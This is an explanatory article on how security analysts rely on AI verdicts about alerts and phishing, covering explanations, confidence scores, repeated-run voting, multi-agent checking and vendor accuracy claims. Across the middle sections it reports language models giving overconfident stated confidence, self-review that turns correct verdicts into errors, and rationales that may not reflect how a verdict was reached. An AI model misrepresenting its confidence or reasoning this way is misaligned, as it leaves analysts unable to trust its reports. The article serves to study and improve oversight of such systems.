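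The study is weak evidence about reliance. Participants always had an explanation, so the study can't show that any style is better than none. It also doesn't report separate results for right and wrong recommendations. Rajhans's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a higher score could mean over-reliance. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

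Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, observed 21 master's students working on security tasks in two focus groups, one of 11 students who worked unaided and one of 10 who could use a language model. The largest reported gap was on a legitimate message, which 18% of the unaided group and 88% of the aided group recognised as harmless. On one of the hardest questions, several people in the aided group chose the wrong defence. Pekaric and colleagues interpret their results partly as automation bias, but they didn't plant wrong advice, so the study can't show how often people accepted a model's mistakes. They also don't describe assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

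### When checking is cheaper than solving

One possible reason an explanation helps with a logic question but not with a visual puzzle is that a written argument can be easy to compare with the text of the question, while checking a description of shapes may take as much work as solving the puzzle.

As with referrals, checking a verdict is worthwhile only if the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs the effort. If checking takes as much work as investigating from scratch, the analyst might as well ignore the verdict and do that. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes errors easier to find, but not just by making the verdict sound reasonable.

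In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When the explanation was hard to follow, people again relied on the AI too much. A bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, as one would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against what they lose by being wrong.

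Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

Some explanations of phishing verdicts are easier for an analyst to check than others. In Microsoft's trial, the explanation for one malicious verdict was a fake DocuSign notification with a link to an unrelated domain, which an analyst can confirm in seconds. For one benign verdict, the explanation was that the analysis had found no evidence of phishing, which an analyst can confirm only by repeating the search. This difference could be one reason analysts deferred more to benign verdicts, though Bono didn't test it.

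A field study in a working SOC shows how much it can matter whether analysts can easily check a tool's output. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on a language model at a large university, where most of the analysts are students. The assistant looks up the addresses in an alert, searches the logs and drafts a report. At first it reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks.

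The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have generated fake screenshots. Over the next two months, analysts used the assistant on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. This was not a controlled comparison. Only six analysts took part, they chose which tickets to use the assistant on, and its design changed in other ways during the study.

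A screenshot shows that a reputation service listed an address as malicious, but not that the service was right.

More use doesn't mean better reliance either, but these analysts were selective. They kept some or all of the drafted text on 91% of tickets but the verdict on only 67%. They closed seven tickets as benign after the assistant had labeled the activity malicious. They never changed a benign verdict to malicious, and the published counts imply that they kept all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody established the true labels independently. If the assistant had missed an attack and analysts had deferred to it, as they did in Microsoft's trial, the record would look the same.

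### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to change when people see the machine's answer. Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, one made them wait for it and one showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

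Deciding first can also cause under-reliance, because people may hold on to their own answers. In the staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants got fewer than half the puzzles right in the end, although the interface showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show whether deciding first helped or hurt.

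An independent decision adds the time of a full review if the team would have closed the alert unread, but it may add little time if an analyst was going to review the alert anyway. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the verdicts worked through the whole queue only 11% faster than the control group, and this difference was not statistically significant.

A team could hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has judged the email. At the control group's error rates, an analyst who reviewed the 20 emails that the agent had called benign would disagree with it on seven or eight, usually including the missed attack. The analyst would then have to recheck all of these, most of which would be the analyst's own false alarms. Doing this for every email would add a lot of work, but it would be manageable for a sample or for messages to staff who can approve large payments. The team should also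 record the analyst's first decision, because the analyst might withdraw a correct objection after seeing the verdict.

Independent decisions may also keep analysts in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted work. They also mention reliance drills, in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A SOC could do this by planting a few deliberately wrong verdicts in the queue, as Bono did. The results would fill in the bottom row of Carla and Dev's table, which ordinary records leave mostly blank.

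### What analysts say they need

People disliked some of the designs that helped them most, so analysts' requests are not a reliable guide to what improves their decisions. Those requests can still reveal information that a detector leaves out. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that the practitioners called false positives were benign triggers, set off by legitimate activity. The study recommends alarms that are reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. A contextual alarm includes facts about the organisation, such as who owns the computer and what that computer normally does.

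Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). Most wanted machine learning to work alongside rules written by people instead of replacing them, although they did not always find the rules easier to interpret. They found explanations somewhat useful for checking a model and understanding an event, but described a gap between what existing methods produce and what their next task requires. For example, an analyst may need to know which computer to isolate and be given only a list of influential features.

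Analysts who can choose how to use a language model seem to use it mainly for supporting work. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) reports on a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire, in which 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven per analyst each month. Most questions concerned routine, low-risk tasks, such as interpreting technical data or editing text.

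At the university SOC, the assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same rule, which detects a kind of network tunnel that lets people outside a network reach a computer inside it. Such tunnels would be suspicious on many company networks, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set them up on their own devices. The assistant had no tool for looking up that context.

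## Judging a language model's verdict on a security alert

A classifier gets the same kinds of features for every file. A language model that investigates an alert chooses which records to look up, so the evidence behind its verdict can differ from one alert to the next.

A language model works on text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats. To investigate an alert, the model works with a program that can search the organisation's logs:

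1. The program gives the model the alert and a list of searches it can request.
2. The model writes a request, such as one for every login by a certain user in the past day.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model requests another search or writes a verdict with its reasons.

An analyst might read in a language model's output that an alert is benign because the account had seven successful logins from one internal address and no failed attempts. This explanation is easier to question than a score of 0.03 because the analyst can look up each claim. But a model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong verdict, and the text doesn't come with a tested estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. Developers have tried to get a reliability score from the model's own statements, from its token probabilities, and from agreement between repeated runs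 or several agents.

### Confidence stated by the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates an answer such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on 350 reports about attackers and their methods. The models were inconsistent and overconfident, and giving them examples or further training only partly helped. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measured models' stated confidence in the security of code. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini.

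Those are older models, but recent tests of agents also find overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods tested. The paper suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen instead of criticising it. The paper recommends using the confidence scores to rank answers, and treating them as probabilities only if developers recalibrate them.

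Confidence scores vary widely in how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one (50% for random scores) ranged from 58% to 94% across twelve sets of results on general agent tasks. In *Pinocchio* (2026), it was only 57% to 65% for three models. *Pinocchio* also describes many answers that a model gave with 100% confidence but a separately trained program rated less than 1% likely to be correct, and all of them were wrong.

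### Token probabilities

Developers can also read the probability that the model gave to the word "malicious" in its verdict. If the model writes only a label, this probability works much like a classifier's score. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, found that the probability stops being useful when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model has written that the evidence points to an attack, the label is almost certain to be "malicious", whether or not that is correct, so the probability shows only that the label matches the preceding text.

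Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and to estimate whether the label is correct. They trained the system on eight weeks of human-labelled alerts, validated it on the next two weeks, and tested it on the week after that. It was right on 82.6% of the 42,686 test alerts. At the threshold for closing alerts automatically, it covered 64.8% of the benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model that wrote only a label. An untrained model used as the checker could not identify any verdicts reliable enough to act on automatically.

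The threshold was meant to make 98% of automatic closures correct, and it did so on the validation data. On the test data, only 90.8% were correct. At that rate, about 92 of every 1,000 alerts closed automatically would be malicious, compared with 20 at the target rate. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the 64.8% figure and the 98% target but leaves out this drop.

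*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares token probability with stated confidence on 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. Stated confidence averaged 55%, much closer to the actual accuracy than token probability, which averaged 97%. But the two scores were about equally good at ranking right decisions above wrong ones. Temperature scaling lowered the average token probability to 53% without improving the ranking.

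*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two measures based on token probabilities in three simulated environments. The table lists the rankings from these studies, none of which used security alerts. Because the tasks differ, comparing rows from different studies does not show which score is best.

| Score | Study | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one |
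|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | *Pinocchio* | 57–65% |
| Stated confidence | *Confidence Comes from Experience* | 58–94% |
| Rating by a model acting as judge | *Confidence Comes from Experience* | 63–96% |
| Stated confidence | *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* | 65% |
| Token probability | *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* | 64% |
| Probability of the whole output | *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | 59–76% |
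| Entropy of the token probabilities | *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | 67–81% |

The ranges are wide enough that a team would have to test a score on its own alerts before using it to decide which verdicts to review.

### Agreement across repeated runs

Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that investigates the same alert twice can reach different verdicts. A team can run the investigation several times, take the majority verdict, and treat a split vote as a sign of doubt. Suppose a model investigates each of 100 alerts five times:

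| Vote | Alerts | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 4 to 1 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 to 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

An analyst who reviews the 20 alerts with split votes would find six of the ten errors. The other four are among the unanimous verdicts, 95% of which are correct.

Voting can also make the verdicts worse, because it favours whichever verdict the model tends to reach. If each run has a 70% chance of recognising an attack and the runs are independent, a majority of three will recognise it 78% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will recognise it only 35% of the time. Runs of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may all make the same poor search.

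In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested a majority vote of three investigations on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The vote missed 122 of the 225 (54.2%), while a single investigation with at most three searches missed 91.

In *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, Karbab (2026) uses repeated runs of a language model to decide which files a person should review. His malware detector, MAGMA, compares a new file's code with similar code from known files, and five runs of the model then vote on the verdict. Karbab reports 98.4% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for a single run and 95.8% without the language model. He measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which averaged between 0.12 and 0.14 when the verdict was right and between 0.82 and 0.86 when it was wrong.

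The difference looks large, but averages don't show how many wrong verdicts were unanimous. The results for different thresholds are also hard to reconcile. Five votes can only give an entropy of 0, 0.72 or 0.97, so thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 would mark the same files as doubtful. Yet Karbab reports that MAGMA referred 4.2% of files at 0.80 and 0.5% at 0.95 or above. Until someone explains this discrepancy, his figures are weak evidence that the measure can find errors.

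### Empty searches and evidence coverage

All of these scores can be high even if the model never received the record that would have changed its verdict. Evidence coverage separately measures whether the system retrieved the records its verdict depends on. Suppose a login alert is harmless only if the login came from the user's own computer, no failed attempts came before it, and nothing unusual happened afterwards. If the system checked only the first two conditions, its coverage is two out of three. An analyst can see this from the list of searches, without repeating the investigation.

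The analyst also needs to know whether each search completed, because a failed search provides no evidence. A completed search that found nothing may mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched the wrong computer or too short a period.

To study what models do in this situation, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, and had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, search it. They compared five ways of organising the investigation, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The table shows how often three of these methods dismissed an attack alert as harmless.

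| Type of investigation | Attacks dismissed when no search found records | Attacks dismissed when at least one search did |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with up to three searches | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| Step by step, with up to five searches | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Followed by the model's review of its own work | 96.2% | 37.6% |

Across all five approaches, the model dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after its searches found no records. So 18.4% of these dismissals were wrong, while attacks made up 18.0% of all the alerts. An alert dismissed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, so an analyst could have learned almost nothing from the verdict.

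The empty searches may not have caused all of these mistakes, because an attack that leaves few traces is harder both to find in the logs and to recognise. But the model did not make up for the missing evidence by searching more. Four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though a dismissed alert may never be checked again.

Asking the model to review its own verdicts did not help either. It changed 95 of them, correcting 16 and turning 79 correct ones into errors. It made 74 of these changes without finding any new record.

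More context can make a language model's verdicts considerably more accurate. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that the share of correct AI verdicts in its own security operations center rose from 60% to 92%. It kept the same model but gave its agents the investigation guide for each detection rule, data on users' risk, and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. These figures are the company's own, and past closure reasons could also pass on analysts' mistakes.

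### AIDA and agreement between agents

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the investigation among four roles. The Strategist requests searches and proposes a verdict. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Adversary sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides or requests more evidence. It may dismiss an alert only if evidence shows that the activity was harmless or the search was complete enough to justify closing it.

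On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five approaches. A perfect system would have escalated 18.0%, so almost all of AIDA's extra escalations were attack alerts that the other approaches had missed.

Much of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than from debate between agents. The Strategist's instructions already include a warning that finding nothing is not evidence that an alert is benign. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance.

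The Adversary also rates the strength of its challenge from 0 to 1, which could serve as a reliability score. In one case, the Strategist labeled seven ordinary mail logins an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary rated its challenge at 0.85, and the Judge correctly dismissed the alert. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all correctly, and the challenge was rated at least 0.8 each time.

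For the other 1,216 alerts, the challenge was never above 0.2. These include all 19 of AIDA's final errors, so an analyst who looked only at alerts with a strong challenge would have missed every error. The roles share the same retrieved evidence, so they can all reach the same wrong verdict when that evidence is incomplete. In a second scenario, AIDA searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attack and found only the original alert. All three reasoning roles then wrongly dismissed the alert.

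The main test also has an important weakness, because a system can score well on it without investigating alerts well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958. AIDA had no access to the labels, though its designers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

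The second scenario, which used the instructions unchanged, is better evidence. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones. But 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 75% to almost 100%. Attacks are also far rarer in practice. If only one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack, as at the supercomputing centre in Illinois, AIDA's error rates on the main test would produce about 120 false alarms for every attack it caught.

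### False assurances from other tools

A system can retrieve every relevant record and still reach the wrong verdict if one of the records is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with language models that look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The models received functions from before and after developers fixed a flaw, along with notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it.

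The researchers replaced some of the notes with either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that a check in the repaired code was missing. In total, they collected 16,572 verdicts from eleven model configurations.

Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models often looked for and found a check that a note described as missing, but they were much less likely to question a note that described the check as present.

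A language model that triages alerts could inherit errors in the same way. Suppose a reputation service wrongly lists an attacker's address as harmless, and the model therefore calls the alert benign with 95% confidence. The analyst sees a clean reputation, a benign verdict and high confidence, but all three depend on the same mistake. The experiment used code instead of alerts, so the effect on alerts could be larger or smaller.

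Telling the model to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. When the notes gave false assurances, this method raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance. An analyst judging an alert could likewise start by checking any assurance that the verdict depends on, for example by looking up the address in a second reputation service.

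### Whether a written rationale shows how the model reached its verdict

An analyst can check whether the claims in a model's rationale are true, but that doesn't show whether those claims determined the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. It also cites evidence that correct verdicts on vulnerable code often come with fabricated or unverifiable reasons.

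When a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the verdict depends on that text. In the system Khanna and colleagues built, the label follows almost automatically from the reasoning. But the model may have written the reasoning to fit a conclusion it was already likely to reach.

The way Khanna and colleagues trained the system gives some cause for caution, because part of the training material consisted of explanations written to support a known answer. When the model got a training example wrong, they gave a model the correct answer and asked it to explain why that answer was right. Many of the explanations simply mentioned that the answer had been provided. The researchers then rewrote the instructions and kept only explanations that another model judged to read like independent analysis.

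A later stage of training rewarded the model for giving the correct label in the correct format, but not for the quality of its reasons. The system's rationales may still be faithful, but an analyst can't treat a rationale as a record of how the model reached its verdict just because it sounds like independent analysis.

A team can test a rationale by changing one of the facts it cites and running the model again, much as researchers test explanations of classifiers by removing features. Suppose the model labels an alert malicious, and its rationale cites the unfamiliar program that started the process. If the verdict stays the same after the team replaces that program with a familiar one, either the fact didn't matter or the other evidence was enough on its own. The team would need to run each version several times, since the verdict can also change by chance.

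A rationale can be useful even if it is not faithful. It gives the analyst specific claims to check, and a claim that contradicts the logs is a good reason to distrust the verdict. If every claim is true, the model may still have left out the evidence that matters most.

### A claim of 99.7% agreement with analysts

In 2026, Stellar Cyber, a security software company, announced that its automatic triage system reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time in customer trials that lasted 124 days and covered 138,475 alerts. How much this figure means depends on who checked the verdicts, what they had seen beforehand, and which alerts the company counted.

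The company calls the study independent, but its announcement doesn't name an outside organisation that conducted it. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, which repeats the announcement, attributes the findings to reports customers submitted. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* describes the reports as ones customers received. If the company wrote the reports, the customers may have had less control over what counted as agreement.

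The announcement refers readers to a separate account of the methods and does not state how many alerts the analysts judged. Judging all 138,475 would have taken about 11,500 hours at five minutes each. The announcement also does not state whether the analysts saw the system's verdicts before judging the alerts, as they would in normal use. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the product manual, describes a screen that shows the verdict and the reasons for it. The analyst can then confirm or override the verdict. The manual recommends prioritizing alerts that the system calls true positives or inconclusive.

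If the trials worked the same way and the company counted every unchanged verdict as agreement, the 99.7% would include alerts that no analyst had examined. Even a careful review would not have been independent, since analysts in Microsoft's trial missed far more attacks after seeing a benign verdict.

The two articles also disagree about what the company's other main figure, 64% closed as false positives, is a share of:

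| What the 64% is a share of | Total | Closed as false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts that the system issued | About 12,570 | 8,047 |
| All alerts in the trials | 138,475 | About 88,600 |
| All false positives in the trials | Not given | Not given |

The first row follows the article on analysts' time, which gives the count of 8,047. The second follows the text of the announcement, and the third follows one of its headings. The 1,875 alerts escalated as real threats support the first row, because they are 15% of 12,570 and the announcement gives the same share for escalations. If that row is right, the system closed about 6% of the 138,475 alerts, not 64%.

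The same uncertainty affects the agreement figure. A disagreement rate of 0.3% would mean about 38 disagreements among 12,570 verdicts or about 415 among 138,475 alerts. A customer can't tell from either number how many of the disagreements were about attacks that the system had closed. To find out, the customer would need analysts to judge a random sample of the 8,047 closed alerts without seeing the verdicts.

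CrowdStrike says its Charlotte AI triage product agrees with the company's analysts more than 98% of the time. A newer system from its researchers was right on 82.6% of the alerts in their test. The systems and tests differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but a buyer shouldn't treat an agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy on new alerts.

Practitioners report many more problems than these figures might suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* describes a 2026 SANS Institute survey of 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders. In it, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* adds that AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds of practitioners at least once in the past year, and 9% of practitioners more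 than twenty times.

These answers are consistent with a 99.7% success rate. At that rate, an analyst who receives 20 verdicts a day for 250 working days would see 15 errors among 5,000 verdicts a year. The survey also covers many uses of AI besides triage. The share of organisations actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in the same period, so more people had a chance to notice its faults. The survey shows that many people have encountered errors, but it does not measure how often a particular system makes them.
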